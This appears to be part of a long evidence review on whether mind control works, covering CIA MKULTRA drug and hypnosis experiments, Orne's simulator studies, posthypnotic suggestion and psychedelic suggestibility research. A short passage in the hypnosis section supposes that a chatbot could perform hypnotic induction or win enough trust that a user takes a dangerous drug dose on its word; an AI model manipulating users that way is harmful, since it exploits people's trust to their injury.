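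In a more direct test, researchers at Yale asked nine volunteers to reveal something shameful from their past and invent a story to cover it up. A second investigator then gave them sodium amytal and cross-examined them. The psychologically healthy volunteers could stick to their invented stories, while the more neurotic ones confessed more easily and sometimes admitted to things they had never done.

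The paper concluded that anyone who could hold out under ordinary intensive interrogation could probably hold out under drugs too. The drugs' most useful effect was that people woke up believing they had revealed more than they had. Gerson and Victoroff took advantage of this by pretending that a soldier had already confessed and asking him for more details. This deception might not require a real drug. The paper suggested a placebo could work on some people, and cited a police writer who claimed that merely threatening suspects with a truth drug had produced confessions.

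Even a perfect truth drug would not give an interrogator lasting control over someone. A man who gives away a password while sedated has done one thing, with the interrogator beside him and the drug still working. When he wakes up, he can change the password and warn his employer. To have lasting control, the interrogator would need to get him to do something days later, when he was sober, on his own and free to refuse.

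Amnesia can hide an interrogation, which is useful to a spy, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to obey either. If Maria, the engineer with the confidential file, loses all memory of last night, she will go to work this morning with the same loyalties she had yesterday.

Maria would also need a clear head to steal the file, because she would have to remember which one to take, choose her moment and think of an excuse if a colleague walked in. According to the CIA's paper, barbiturates weaken a person's will to resist, but they also garble speech and interfere with the information the interrogator wants. A drug that did this to Maria would make the theft much harder for her. Posthypnotic suggestion is at least meant to affect what someone does after the session, which may be one reason the CIA kept paying for hypnosis research.

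### LSD given to people without their knowledge

The CIA was particularly interested in LSD, a drug that causes hallucinations in tiny doses. The agency had received reports that the Soviet Union had tried to buy the world's entire supply. One officer who worked with the drug later said he and his colleagues had been "literally terrified" of what it could do in the wrong hands.

On 19 November 1953, Gottlieb and his deputy, Robert Lashbrook, tested LSD on a group of army scientists who worked with the CIA on biological weapons. They were all staying at a cabin in Maryland, where Lashbrook served the scientists Cointreau containing the drug after dinner. About 20 minutes later, Gottlieb told them what they had drunk. The group became too boisterous to continue the meeting. A CIA official later claimed that the scientists had agreed beforehand that an unannounced experiment would be desirable.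 Their superior, Vincent Ruwet, remembered no such discussion and said they would have objected strongly.

One of the scientists, Frank Olson, became depressed over the following days and showed signs of paranoia. Ruwet and Lashbrook took him to New York to see Harold Abramson, an allergist with no degree in psychiatry, whom they chose because he had experience with LSD and the CIA had cleared him. In the early hours of 28 November, Olson fell to his death from the tenth-floor hotel room he was sharing with Lashbrook. The official verdict was suicide, but his family and others have doubted it. Dulles criticised Gottlieb for not properly considering the rights of the people he drugged, in a letter accompanied by a covering note that it was not a reprimand.

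The testing continued for almost ten more years. George White, a federal narcotics agent who called himself Morgan Hall, ran apartments for the CIA in New York and San Francisco. The tester might meet a stranger in a bar, invite him back and put LSD in his food or drink, while CIA staff sometimes watched through a one-way mirror. The tests were meant to explore what LSD could do in operations, including interrogation and "provoking erratic behavior". In 1979 Gottlieb estimated that there had been about 40 tests on unwitting people, using doses of roughly 80 micrograms. He was recalling events from many years earlier, and the CIA had no records to check his figure against.

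Earman saw that these tests could teach the CIA very little. The people conducting them weren't trained scientific observers, and they seldom saw a subject after the first few hours. In several cases the subject was ill for hours or days, and at least one went to hospital, but the agent could only make cautious enquiries later. Earman thought the tests might still help the CIA practise giving people drugs secretly and recognise the first outward effects.

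If LSD had made people obedient, White's tests would probably have missed it. He had no control group, and some of his subjects were informers or suspected criminals, who may have had their own reasons to please him.

Forty people is also a small sample. If a drug gave control over 7% of the people who took it, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that it worked on none of the 40, even if researchers ran every test perfectly (0.93^40 ≈ 0.05).

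Still, Gottlieb's testimony suggests that LSD would make a poor tool for control. In the U.S. Senate's *Report of Proceedings Testimony of Sidney Gottlieb* (1975), he discussed LSD and Meretran, a stimulant that the CIA used in interrogations. He said that after a lot of work, he and his colleagues had found people's reactions to the drugs "a little unpredictable", with "no standard sequence of events" in how they behaved. Helms had asked for a mental state that his staff could predict for each individual, and without that predictability a controller can't choose what the person will do.

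The National Security Archive's *LSD, Assassination Plots, Domestic Spying Highlights of Sidney Gottlieb Depositions* accompanied the release of more of Gottlieb's testimony in October 2025. One of its headlines quotes a description of the LSD tests and operations as "probably not a high pay-off program".

### Cameron's patients in Montreal

The experiments that most resembled the popular idea of brainwashing took place at the Allan Memorial Institute, a psychiatric hospital at McGill University in Montreal. The psychiatrist Ewen Cameron received CIA money there through a foundation run by Harold Wolff, who had written the study of Communist interrogation with Hinkle.

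Cameron tried to break down his psychiatric patients' ways of thinking and behaving with long periods of drugged sleep and repeated electroshocks, a method he called "depatterning". He also used "psychic driving", playing recorded messages repeatedly to drugged patients. The National Security Archive says that this lasted for weeks or months, and describes it as psychological torture intended to reprogram their minds. Many of the patients would have expected the hospital to help them.

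One of them, Velma Orlikow, later sued over what had happened to her. When her lawyers questioned Gottlieb under oath in 1983, he repeatedly said he couldn't remember the details of the CIA's relationship with Cameron. Stephen Kinzer, Gottlieb's biographer, writes that the CIA's drug experiments and special interrogations left hundreds of people psychologically damaged and others "permanently shattered". His figure covers Gottlieb's work as a whole, not just the patients in Montreal.

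Cameron had more power over his patients than almost any interrogator, since he controlled their sleep, their medicine and what they heard. Yet the National Security Archive's account of the documents includes no patient who later did what Cameron had chosen for them. Damaging someone's mind is much easier than directing it, and a patient who has lost her memory or can no longer look after herself will also be worse at following complicated instructions.

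### Did the CIA want a programmed agent?

Gottlieb always objected to the idea that his programme had tried to create a "Manchurian Candidate", a phrase from a novel and film in which Communists programme an American soldier to kill on command. "The program never did that," he said in the 1983 deposition, and he dismissed the idea as an invention of Marks, whose book on the subject has the phrase in its title.

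The documents make Gottlieb's denial hard to accept in full. ARTICHOKE staff described their project as developing techniques for interrogations and for other secret activities "where control of an individual is desired". In a memo, the CIA's director of security set the goal of controlling people's activities and mental capacities "whether willing or not". Helms's proposal for MKULTRA, which Gottlieb ran, mentioned implanting suggestions.

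Officials used the word "control" for different things. In a memo from July 1953, one hoped that drugs would let the CIA "gain control of bodies" if it had to get people out of Europe during a Soviet attack. He seems to have meant that unconscious people are easier to move. In other documents, control meant getting answers from a prisoner or making someone behave badly enough to ruin his reputation.

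The CIA spent years looking for ways to control individuals, but it is less clear that MKULTRA ever set out to create an assassin who would act on a signal. Gottlieb testified in a lawsuit about harm to a patient, which gave him a strong motive to make the programme sound less sinister. His statement that "the program never did that" could also mean either that his staff never tried or that they tried and failed.

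### How much the failure proves

Perhaps someone did succeed, and the proof was shredded in 1973. Witnesses at the later hearings had reasons to play down what they had done. Philip Goldman, a former CIA employee, told senators he couldn't remember the substance of the San Francisco project, even after Senator Edward Kennedy showed him a report on it that Goldman had signed.

CIA officials' private discussions are better evidence. After Earman's report, Helms and Gottlieb tried to persuade the agency's leaders to let them keep testing drugs on unwitting Americans. A working method of control would have been their best argument. Instead, officials at a meeting about the testing discussed whether they would need more tests to "operationally prove out these drugs", which suggests that the drugs were still unproven after ten years. The CIA froze the testing, and officials who checked in 1975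 found no record that anyone had lifted the freeze. The agency also cut MKULTRA's budget every year until the programme ended in the late 1960s.

The CIA's later recruiting methods also suggest that it had no drug that could make people spy. In 1977 it told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that its psychologists studied potential foreign agents to work out how best to persuade them. They interviewed these people when they could, sometimes gave them a psychological test disguised as an intelligence test, and had specialists analyse their handwriting. The agency said it gave no drugs to the people it assessed. It would have wanted to say that in any case, but it would have had little use for handwriting analysis if it had such a drug.

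John Gittinger, a psychologist who worked on brainwashing during his 26 years at the CIA, told the same hearing that by the early 1960s he was satisfied that no secret technique existed. He thought that captors got their results through isolation, long stress and interrogation, as Hinkle and Wolff had found. He complained that *The Manchurian Candidate* had "made something impossible look plausible".

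A failed search is strong evidence that something doesn't exist only if the search would probably have found it. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially sees a 50% chance that a usable method of control exists. If the CIA had an 80% chance of finding such a method if one existed, its failure should lower that estimate to about 17%. If its work was so poor that it had only a 30% chance, the estimate should fall to about 41%.

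It is hard to judge how much the CIA's research shows about mind control. The agency had plenty of money and was willing to do things to people that no ethics committee would allow. But secrecy kept outside scientists from criticising the research, and the people running the covert tests had no comparison groups and kept few notes. Some of the other studies used prisoners in Kentucky who were addicted to drugs, and researchers rewarded them with the drug they were addicted to. Their cooperation shows the power of an incentive, but it isn't evidence of whether LSD makes people obedient.

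The CIA's failure is fairly good evidence that the drugs and shock treatments of the 1950s offered no easy way to control people, but much weaker evidence that no method could ever work. The failure also has little bearing on what conversation alone can do, because the CIA put most of its effort into chemicals, and the people it experimented on were often drugged, locked up or both.

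## Experiments on hypnosis and acts against a person's will

Experiments provide poor evidence that hypnosis can make anyone act against their will, although it looks better suited to controlling people than drugs are, because a posthypnotic suggestion is meant to work later, when the person is awake and alone. In the experiments, hypnotised people reached for venomous snakes and threw what they had good reason to think was acid in a researcher's face, but unhypnotised people did the same things when the same researcher asked them to.

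### What hypnosis is and who responds to it

Hypnosis uses focused attention and suggestions to change a person's experience or behaviour. It usually starts with an induction, in which the hypnotist asks the person to relax and concentrate. The hypnotist then makes suggestions, for example that the person's arm is too heavy to lift or that a mosquito is buzzing around the room. People who respond well often say that the arm really wouldn't move, or that the mosquito annoyed them.

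Suggestibility is how readily a person responds to suggestions like these. On the Harvard and Stanford scales, two standard tests, people go through an induction, hear 12 suggestions and score a point for each one they respond to. ICSA Today compares the ability to a talent for maths or music. Most people have a moderate amount, some have a lot and a few have none. A person's level stays fairly stable over many years. Most people are never suggestible enough to forget a session because the hypnotist told them to.

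Researchers disagree about why hypnotised people behave as they do. On the altered-state view, hypnosis changes a person's awareness, which produces the unusual behaviour. On the social-cognitive view, no special state is needed, and people respond because of what they expect, want and think the situation calls for. Their responses can still be genuine, as when someone cries at a film.

There is some evidence for each view. According to *Hypnosis*, an overview of the research, the psychiatrist Martin Orne told hypnotised people that they would not be aware of a chair in front of them. Some said they saw no chair but walked around it anyway. People who were only pretending to be hypnotised were more likely to bump into it, so the hypnotised people were probably not just acting. But people also respond to many suggestions without any induction. In Cosmic Pancakes' *John F Kihlstrom Interview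 (Part 2)*, Kihlstrom, a psychologist, describes four studies from 1933 in which an induction cut the time people took to respond to a simple suggestion by 38%. Clark Hull, the psychologist who reported the studies, thought this result would have disappointed traditional authorities on hypnosis.

Neither view settles whether hypnosis can control people. A person might refuse to rob a bank even in an altered state, or agree to rob one just to live up to the hypnotist's expectations. To find out, researchers had to ask people to do dangerous things and see what happened.

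### Snakes and acid

In 1939 L. W. Rowland asked two deeply hypnotised people to reach into a box and pick up a coil of rope, which was really a live rattlesnake. One reached for it and hit a sheet of invisible glass. The other came out of hypnosis and refused to continue. Two more hypnotised people tried to grab the snake even though Rowland hadn't disguised it, and two threw sulphuric acid at an assistant's face after hearing how dangerous the acid was. Rowland also asked 42 unhypnotised people to pick up the snake. All but one were frightened and wouldn't go near the box.

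P. C. Young repeated the study in 1952 with eight deeply hypnotised people, using snakes and nitric acid. Seven did as he asked, although they recoiled from the same acts when awake.

The comparisons in these experiments were unfair, so the results don't establish that hypnosis is very powerful. Orne and Evans (1965) pointed out in *Social control in the psychological experiment* that Rowland and Young had pressed the hypnotised people hard to comply but had not pressed the others in the same way. The hypnotised people might have obeyed because of the pressure.

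Participants also pick up on what a researcher wants. *Demand characteristics in psychological research*, from Hypnosis and Suggestion, explains Orne's view that most participants try to be "good subjects" and want the experiment to succeed. A psychologist who expects hypnotised people to grab the snake and other people to refuse may unintentionally reveal this to both groups.

Orne and Evans dealt with this problem by using simulators, unhypnotised participants told to act as if hypnotised. They chose six students who had not responded to at least two long attempts to hypnotise them. Evans told these students to try to fool Orne, an experienced hypnotist. Orne ran the sessions without knowing who was pretending, so he couldn't treat the two groups differently.

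The experiment took place at the University of Sydney in 1960 and followed Young's procedure closely. Each participant sat in front of a box and took out a coin, a piece of chalk, a harmless lizard and a harmless snake. An assistant in thick gloves then put in a red-bellied black snake, whose bite the researchers considered potentially fatal. A sheet of glass slid silently across the opening before Orne told the participant to pick up the snake.

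Next, Orne poured fuming nitric acid into a beaker and let it eat away at a halfpenny for about a minute. He told the participant to take the coin out with a bare hand and plunge the hand into soapy water. During the washing, someone swapped the acid for a harmless liquid of the same colour. Orne then said that the participant was furious with Evans, sitting at the other end of the box, and must throw the acid in his face.

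| Group | Tried to pick up the snake | Tried to take the coin from the acid | Threw the "acid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnotised | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Simulators | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Awake, and Orne acted as if they would comply | At least 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Awake, and Orne acted as if they would refuse | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| The five hypnotised people who complied, awake the next day | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

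The sixth hypnotised participant got so upset at the sight of the lizard that the researchers stopped.

If hypnosis had caused these acts, the simulators should have refused. All six went ahead, and some threw the beaker as well as the liquid. Something common to both groups must therefore have been enough to produce the acts, so hypnosis isn't needed to explain them.

The participants most likely complied because they trusted the researchers. In interviews afterwards, nearly everyone who had complied said they had felt uneasy but sure that no one would let them get hurt. They supposed that someone had removed the snake's venom, or that Evans would duck. One participant decided that Evans was an illusion made with mirrors. Orne and Evans also tried the tasks informally on other members of the faculty, who were not taking part in an experiment. All of them refused even to take the coin out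 of the acid, and persuasion did not change their minds.

Still, the study doesn't show that hypnosis has no effect. When almost everyone complies without hypnosis, it can't raise the rate much, and groups of six are too small to reveal a modest difference. The hypnotised participants did say they had been more passive and less worried about the consequences than when awake. Orne and Evans accepted that they had not settled whether hypnosis can produce antisocial behaviour, but they had removed the best evidence that it can. Part of their funding came from the Human Ecology Fund, the CIA front that had supported Ewen Cameron's work in Montreal, but the CIA would presumably have preferred the opposite result.

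### Why better experiments are hard to run

A proper test would need participants who believed the act was really wrong or dangerous. In the early 1970s the psychologist William Coe and his colleagues tried to arrange this by asking students to help with what looked like a heroin sale. Hypnosis didn't appear to make the students more willing, though the studies were small. Some of the students may still have guessed that the university was behind it. A more convincing deception would have been harder to justify, because the students would have gone home believing they had agreed to deal heroin.

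The experiments also failed to end the argument because each side could explain away any result, as Orne (1972) describes in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?* W. R. Wells, who thought hypnosis could compel people, blamed refusals on shallow hypnosis or poor technique. Milton Erickson, who thought it couldn't, said that anyone who complied must already have wanted to do it. Other researchers got contradictory results when they asked hypnotised people to steal a dollar bill or to resist a suggestion for a reward. Orne attributed the differences to what each hypnotist expected and conveyed.

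He also retold a story from the 1880s about a deeply hypnotised woman at the Salpêtrière, a Paris hospital. In front of magistrates and other visitors, she stabbed people with rubber daggers and gave them powdered sugar as poison. After the visitors left, the students told her that she was alone and would undress, and she woke up at once. Like the people who walked around the chair, she seems to have kept track of what was real. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that willingness to commit a pretend murder is weak evidence of willingness to commit a real one.

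### How long a posthypnotic suggestion lasts

A posthypnotic suggestion would give a hypnotist lasting control only if it worked when the hypnotist was absent and the person didn't think anyone was checking.

In 1954 Seymour Fisher told 13 hypnotised people to scratch their right ear whenever they heard the word "psychology". Nine of those who did so stopped when he pretended the experiment was over and used the word in casual conversation. Seven of the nine started again when he hinted that the experiment had resumed. This looks much more like cooperation than compulsion, but they may reasonably have assumed that he meant the instruction to apply only during the experiment.

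Orne, Sheehan and Evans (1968), in *Occurrence of posthypnotic behavior outside the experimental setting*, therefore limited the suggestion to 48 hours. They told 17 highly suggestible people, who averaged about 10 out of 12 on the Stanford scale, to touch their forehead whenever they heard the word "experiment" during that time. Fourteen simulators, who averaged less than 2, heard the same instruction. To test the response outside the experimental setting, a secretary in the waiting room used the word twice as each person left and once when they returned the next day.

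Five of the 17 hypnotised people touched their forehead on both days, and none of the simulators did. The simulators were trying hard to fool the hypnotist, and all but one responded when he casually used the word a few moments after the secretary had. They evidently didn't think they had to respond to the secretary. So the suggestion seems to have worked on a few people even when they saw no reason to perform, which is the best evidence that posthypnotic suggestion is more than playing along.

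However, this falls far short of control. The researchers had picked highly suggestible people, and 12 of the 17 did not respond consistently. The act was also harmless, so nobody had a reason to resist it. And the secretary knew which group some of the participants were in, so she may have given them cues, although Orne and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain the result.

Nicholas Spanos and his colleagues ran a stricter version in 1987, in which students with no apparent link to the study said the cue word somewhere else. Almost none of the participants responded, although they often did in front of the hypnotist, even a week later.

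*Behavioral persistence in carrying out a posthypnotic suggestion beyond the hypnotic context* (Damaser, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2010) reports a 1960s study that tested whether posthypnotic suggestions outlast ordinary requests. The researchers gave each of 29 students 150 addressed postcards to post, one a day. Some students got the instruction only under hypnosis, some only as a polite request while awake, and some both ways.

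Over about ten weeks, students who heard the polite request, with or without the hypnotic suggestion, posted an average of 44 cards. Those given only the hypnotic suggestion posted an average of 20.5. The groups were tiny, and the difference was statistically reliable only among moderately suggestible students, but the results gave no sign that hypnosis produced more persistence than asking. All but five students had already stopped by the time the project's director wrote to tell everyone to stop.

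The interviews help explain why. Students who had agreed to a request thought they should continue for as long as they could, while those given the hypnotic suggestion thought they should continue for as long as they felt compelled to. The highly suggestible students had also been given a suggestion to forget the session, which left some of them confused. One believed the hypnotist had asked for cards for only a week and couldn't work out why there were so many left. A spy chief might want an agent to forget who gave the orders, but an agent who has forgotten the session may also get the orders wrong or find an excuse to drop them.

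Barnier and McConkey got similar results with postcards in 1998. According to Damaser and colleagues, the people who had simply agreed to a request again sent the most cards over 16 weeks. Those acting on a posthypnotic suggestion tended to say that they felt compelled and that sending the cards took little effort. Their descriptions may well have been accurate, but feeling compelled didn't make them continue longer.

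### The CIA's trials

The CIA had tried similar experiments more than a decade before the Sydney experiment became public. *The Search for the "Manchurian Candidate"* (Marks, 1979) describes how Morse Allen, who ran the ARTICHOKE research, took a four-day course from a stage hypnotist in 1951. He then asked young CIA secretaries to stay after work and practised hypnotising them. Under hypnosis they stole secret files and handed them to strangers, stole from each other and started fires.

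On 19 February 1954 Allen put a secretary into a deep trance and told her to stay asleep. He then told a second hypnotised secretary that if she couldn't wake her friend, she would be so enraged that she wouldn't hesitate to kill. Allen had left a pistol nearby, and she had no way of knowing it was unloaded. Although she had earlier said she was afraid of guns, she picked it up and "shot" her friend. Afterwards she seemed to remember nothing and denied that she would ever shoot anyone.

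Allen didn't think this proved much. The secretary probably trusted him and the CIA not to let her do anything terrible, which is how the students in Sydney later explained their own behaviour. He also had no simulators, so he couldn't tell whether an unhypnotised secretary would have fired too, or whether this one was only pretending to have forgotten.

Allen wanted a test in which the person believed they were in danger. Early in 1954, the CIA considered hypnotising a 35-year-old foreigner, who had switched his loyalty to another government, to make him attempt an assassination. The ARTICHOKE team would have had only brief access to him, and Allen thought such a job would take months of preparation. The team was willing to try anyway, but the operation never happened. That summer, Allen's staff planned to hypnotise an agent abroad, tip off the local police that he was a Communist and see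 whether his amnesia survived interrogation. A senior official seems to have objected, and this test apparently never took place either.

At the end of 1954 the research passed to Sidney Gottlieb's MKULTRA staff, who had less faith in the idea. One of them told Marks, "If you have one hundred percent control, you have one hundred percent dependency." If a hypnotist programs Maria to steal the confidential file and scripts every step, she will be stuck as soon as a colleague walks in and asks what she's doing. Letting her improvise an answer would also leave her free to put the file back.

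In 1960 the CIA's counterintelligence staff began another programme that aimed to hypnotise unwitting people quickly and give them lasting amnesia and useful posthypnotic suggestions. The only field test in the released records took place in Mexico City in July 1963. Two officers brought an agent to a motel room and tipped his chair back so that a hypnotist could rush in and hypnotise him. The hypnotist froze, and the officers told the agent they had heard a noise and were protecting him.

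Marks suspected that the agency had gone further in secret, since it had been willing to drug people without their knowledge. He may have been right, but his suspicion doesn't show that hypnosis worked. John Gittinger, the MKULTRA officer responsible for hypnosis, told him that anyone who could be hypnotised could be brought to do the same things in many other ways, and that hypnosis was useless on everyone else.

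### The Hardrup case

In March 1951 a Danish man named Palle Hardrup shot two people dead during a bank robbery in Copenhagen. He later said that Bjørn Nielsen, whom he had met in prison, had hypnotised him into it. In 1954 a court sentenced Nielsen to life in prison for planning the crime and inciting Hardrup to commit it. Paul Reiter, a psychiatrist who had examined Hardrup, wrote a book about the case, *Antisocial or criminal acts and hypnosis*, which Orne (1960) reviewed.

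Unlike the laboratory studies, this case involved real killings. But Hardrup had a strong motive to say that someone else had controlled him. Examining him under hypnosis couldn't settle whether he was telling the truth, because people can fake hypnosis and can lie even when deeply hypnotised, as Orne warned in *The use and misuse of hypnosis in court* (1979). The court also had to decide whether Nielsen was responsible, which he could have been even if he had only talked Hardrup into the robbery.

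Hardrup and Nielsen had known each other for years, and their relationship could explain much of what happened, since people also commit crimes for lovers, gang leaders and cellmates without being hypnotised. Orne (1962), in *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis*, reviewed the experiments and criminal cases and found that they contradicted each other. He later said that every legal case in which hypnosis seemed to produce a destructive act also involved a long and intense relationship, which was enough to explain the act by itself.

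Wójcik (2025), in *Hypnosis as a means of committing a crime*, proposes that the law formally recognise hypnosis as a possible way to commit a crime. Lawmakers could do that without assuming that hypnosis overrides the will, since a criminal might use it only to win a victim's trust.

### Could months of conditioning work?

People who believe in hypnotic control can fairly object that the experiments were too short. Most participants were students who spent a few hours with a hypnotist. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether six months of conditioning could get an unusually suggestible person to commit a crime, and no ethics committee would let a researcher test that.

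Milton Kline, a psychologist who advised the CIA's hypnosis researchers without pay, made this case to Marks. He admitted that not everyone could do it and that it wouldn't work consistently, but he claimed he could create a "patsy", someone who unknowingly takes the blame for a crime, in three months and an assassin in six.

Kline did have some unsettling cases. According to Orne, Kline showed that a hypnotised attorney could be induced to expose himself in what looked like a public place, which the police had discreetly helped to clear. In another case, a doctor told a hypnotised patient that she would kill her pet dog if she kept eating between meals. She kept eating, killed the dog and had a psychotic episode.

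The dog's death was real, and the patient clearly suffered for it. But she depended on a doctor who was furious with her, and Orne thought she might have done the same without hypnosis if the doctor had been equally reckless. The attorney knew he had volunteered for an experiment, and only some hypnotists could get him to do it, which suggests his relationship with them mattered.

Kline's six months present the same difficulty. Anyone who spends half a year working on a suggestible person will build a relationship with them, and may gain a lot of influence for that reason alone. To show that hypnosis added anything, researchers would have to compare people hypnotised over six months with others who got the same attention without hypnosis. Nobody could run that study ethically, so it remains possible that hypnosis adds something.

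Even if Kline was right, his method would not work on most people an attacker might single out. Allen's team estimated that only about one person in five was a good enough hypnotic subject, and they also wanted someone who tended to split off part of their personality. An attacker who could use any employee of a large firm might find somebody suitable, but would still need months of close contact with that person.

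### Hypnosis without a hypnotist in the room

An AI system could presumably perform a hypnotic induction, which mostly consists of saying the right words in a calm voice. Researchers were already using recordings for this half a century ago. *The disappearing hypnotist* (Evans and Orne, 1971) describes an experiment in which participants were hypnotised by a tape recording. The experimenters staged a power failure that cut the recording off partway through, to see how the participants would react.

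The experiments with snakes, acid and postcards all used human hypnotists, so they can't show how people would respond to a chatbot. But the students in Sydney put their hands in acid because they believed a responsible scientist was looking after them, which suggests that a chatbot would have to earn similar trust. Once it had, it might not need hypnosis. Someone who relies on a chatbot for medical advice could take a dangerous dose of a drug because it told them the dose was safe.

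## Experiments on LSD and other drugs

LSD makes people more suggestible for a few hours, and psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, may change some people's outlook for months. Neither effect amounts to control, and there seems to be no published experiment in which a drug made people adopt beliefs or carry out orders that someone else had chosen for them.

### Four effects that people confuse

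Suppose someone who wants the confidential file slips a drug into Maria's drink. She might become intoxicated and feel dizzy, talk too much or see things. She might become more suggestible, so that her arm feels heavy when he tells her it is. She might come to hold a lasting new belief, such as that plants are conscious. Or she might obey him and bring him the file.

Someone who wants to use a drug to make a person steal a file needs that person to obey, and obedience doesn't follow from the drug's other effects. An intoxicated person is often harder to direct than a sober one. Someone who can vividly imagine that their arm is heavy can still refuse to steal, and a new belief about plants gives them no reason to take the file. The CIA hoped its secret LSD tests would produce obedience, but they mostly showed what intoxication looked like.

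### How much LSD raises suggestibility

*The Effects of Psychotomimetic Drugs on Primary Suggestibility* (Sjoberg and Hollister, 1965) tested 24 healthy men at a veterans' hospital in California. Each man took LSD, psilocybin, mescaline (a similar drug found in some cacti) and a mixture of all three, a week apart and in varying order. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew which drug was being used each day. Before each dose and two to three hours after it, a tester gave each man up to 17 increasingly difficult suggestions, stopping if he failed three in a row. About a month after the last drug, the men took the same test before and after a hypnotic induction.

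| Treatment | Average score before (out of 17) | Average score after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mescaline | 3.33 | 5.50 | 2.17 |
| Hypnosis | 2.79 | 4.67 | 1.88 |
| LSD | 3.63 | 5.17 | 1.54 |
| Mixture of the three drugs | 3.33 | 4.75 | 1.42 |
| Psilocybin | 3.46 | 3.54 | 0.08 |

LSD therefore raised suggestibility roughly as much as a hypnotic induction, and the average man on LSD still responded to only about five of the 17 suggestions. The study had no placebo, but psilocybin partly served as a control. If the men had scored higher on LSD just because they expected a strange drug to affect them, their scores should have risen on psilocybin too, and they didn't.

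Sjoberg and Hollister warned against applying their results to other kinds of suggestibility. They had measured whether people move or feel something when another person repeatedly suggests it, but not how much people want to meet someone's expectations. That desire would matter far more to anyone trying to control them.

Almost 50 years later, Robin Carhart-Harris and his colleagues at Imperial College London gave LSD to ten volunteers. *LSD boosts people's suggestibility, raising possibility of clinical uses* (Fradera, 2014) reports that nine were men and all had used psychedelics (drugs such as LSD, psilocybin and mescaline). They received a placebo injection first and an injection of 40 to 80 micrograms of LSD five to ten days later. About two hours after each injection, they closed their eyes and a researcher asked them to imagine things such as exquisite music, time slowing down or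 a finger going numb. They rated these experiences nearly one point higher on a five-point scale after LSD than after the placebo.

Carhart-Harris told New Scientist, in *LSD's Ability To Make Minds Malleable Revisited*, that some suggestions had "a kind of irresistible quality", such as one about imaginary heavy dictionaries. But the volunteers had little reason to resist that suggestion. The test included no act they might have wanted to refuse, and it covered only the hours when the drug was working.

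The study was also small, and everyone had the placebo first, so some of the rise could have come from people being more relaxed the second time. Wießner, Falchi and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *LSD, madness and healing* by giving 24 volunteers a placebo and 50 micrograms of LSD in random order. Suggestibility, measured on the same scale, rose again, so the effect is probably real, even though people can usually tell LSD from a placebo.

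Drugs other than psychedelics can also raise suggestibility. *Effects of cannabis intoxication on primary suggestibility* (1978) found that cannabis raised the suggestibility of 35 people about as much as hypnosis did, and that the effect was gone when they retook the test a week later. Millions of people use cannabis around others without coming under anyone's control.

None of these tests asked people to change an opinion. *LSD-induced increases in social adaptation to opinions similar to one's own* (Duerler, Schilbach and colleagues, 2020) came closer. It tested whether people on 100 micrograms of LSD moved towards other people's views. According to the review *A neurobiological perspective on social influence*, they did so more than usual, but only when those views were already fairly close to their own. This would be little help to someone trying to convert an opponent. A controller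 might try to move a person a long way in many small steps, but the study didn't test that.

### Beliefs months afterwards

*Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who were already planning to take a psychedelic at a ceremony or retreat. Participants answered questions such as whether the mind is entirely a product of the brain, whether another realm exists beyond the physical world, and whether everything in the universe has some kind of mind. Four weeks after the ceremony, they had on average moved away from the view that reality is purely physical. The shift was small to moderate, was still present six months after the ceremony, and was larger among people taking a psychedelic for the first time. Belief in fate had also risen at four weeks, but the rise didn't last in the group as a whole.

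Although 866 people filled in the survey, the comparisons over time use only 122 of them, and people whose views had changed may have been more likely to keep answering. The survey also had no control group, and someone who books an ayahuasca retreat may well expect a spiritual experience and may spend the next six months reading and talking about it.

More than half of the people who started as firm materialists no longer gave that as their preferred view afterwards. Some of this change would be expected even without a drug, because people selected for their strongest answers tend to give milder ones the next time. Many firm dualists, who think that mind and matter are separate, also softened their position.

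Timmermann and colleagues checked their results against a trial in depressed patients. Thirty had two 25-milligram doses of psilocybin, and 29 took the standard antidepressant escitalopram. Only the psilocybin group moved away from materialism. But the difference between the groups was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for change in a single predicted direction and is easier to pass. Also, the patients could probably guess which treatment they were getting.

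Later results are mixed. The online magazine Filter describes a study that questioned 657 people before and after they took psilocybin on their own initiative. Afterwards, they were no more likely to call themselves religious believers, and views such as dualism barely changed. They did, however, attribute more of a mind to things like plants and rocks.

The best controlled evidence on values comes from Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*. They analysed a trial that gave 89 healthy people 10 milligrams of psilocybin, 25 milligrams or a placebo. Twelve weeks later, participants rated how much their values had changed, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). The psilocybin groups averaged about 0.5 and the placebo group 0.1. People who took psilocybin said they appreciated life more and cared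 more about others, but they didn't become more religious. Their personality scores did not differ from the placebo group's.

Even these changes may partly reflect what people expected to happen. The questionnaire asked them to judge in hindsight how they had changed, and most probably knew whether they had taken psilocybin. In the same trial, the researchers measured empathy and social responsibility before and after the dose and found no difference between the groups. Some participants may have come to describe themselves as more caring without becoming so.

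Authoritarian attitudes are more relevant to obedience, because they include a preference for strict obedience to authority. Small earlier studies had suggested that psychedelics weaken these attitudes. *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited* (Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) found no significant change in three studies. *New research challenges the idea that psychedelics reduce authoritarian attitudes* (Dolan, 2026) describes the samples. The first study began with 629 people who already planned to take psychedelics, and 180 were still responding after four weeks. The second gave psilocybin to 28 healthy volunteers. The third involved 59 depressed patients, apparently the same ones whose views on materialism had shifted.

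Dolan notes that the participants started with low authoritarianism scores, so the studies could easily have missed a fall. There was plenty of room for a rise, but none appeared. Psychedelics alone evidently don't make people more authoritarian, but nobody in these studies was trying to make the participants more authoritarian.

### Who chooses the new belief

Changing someone's outlook counts as control only if the controller decides what the new outlook will be. The drug doesn't seem to determine it either. One theory holds that psychedelics loosen people's confidence in beliefs they hold firmly. *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)* reports that people who took 25 milligrams of psilocybin became less sure of their negative beliefs about themselves, and were still less sure four weeks later. The researchers call this support for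 the theory preliminary. Even if the theory is right, a person who becomes less sure of one belief could replace it with almost any other.

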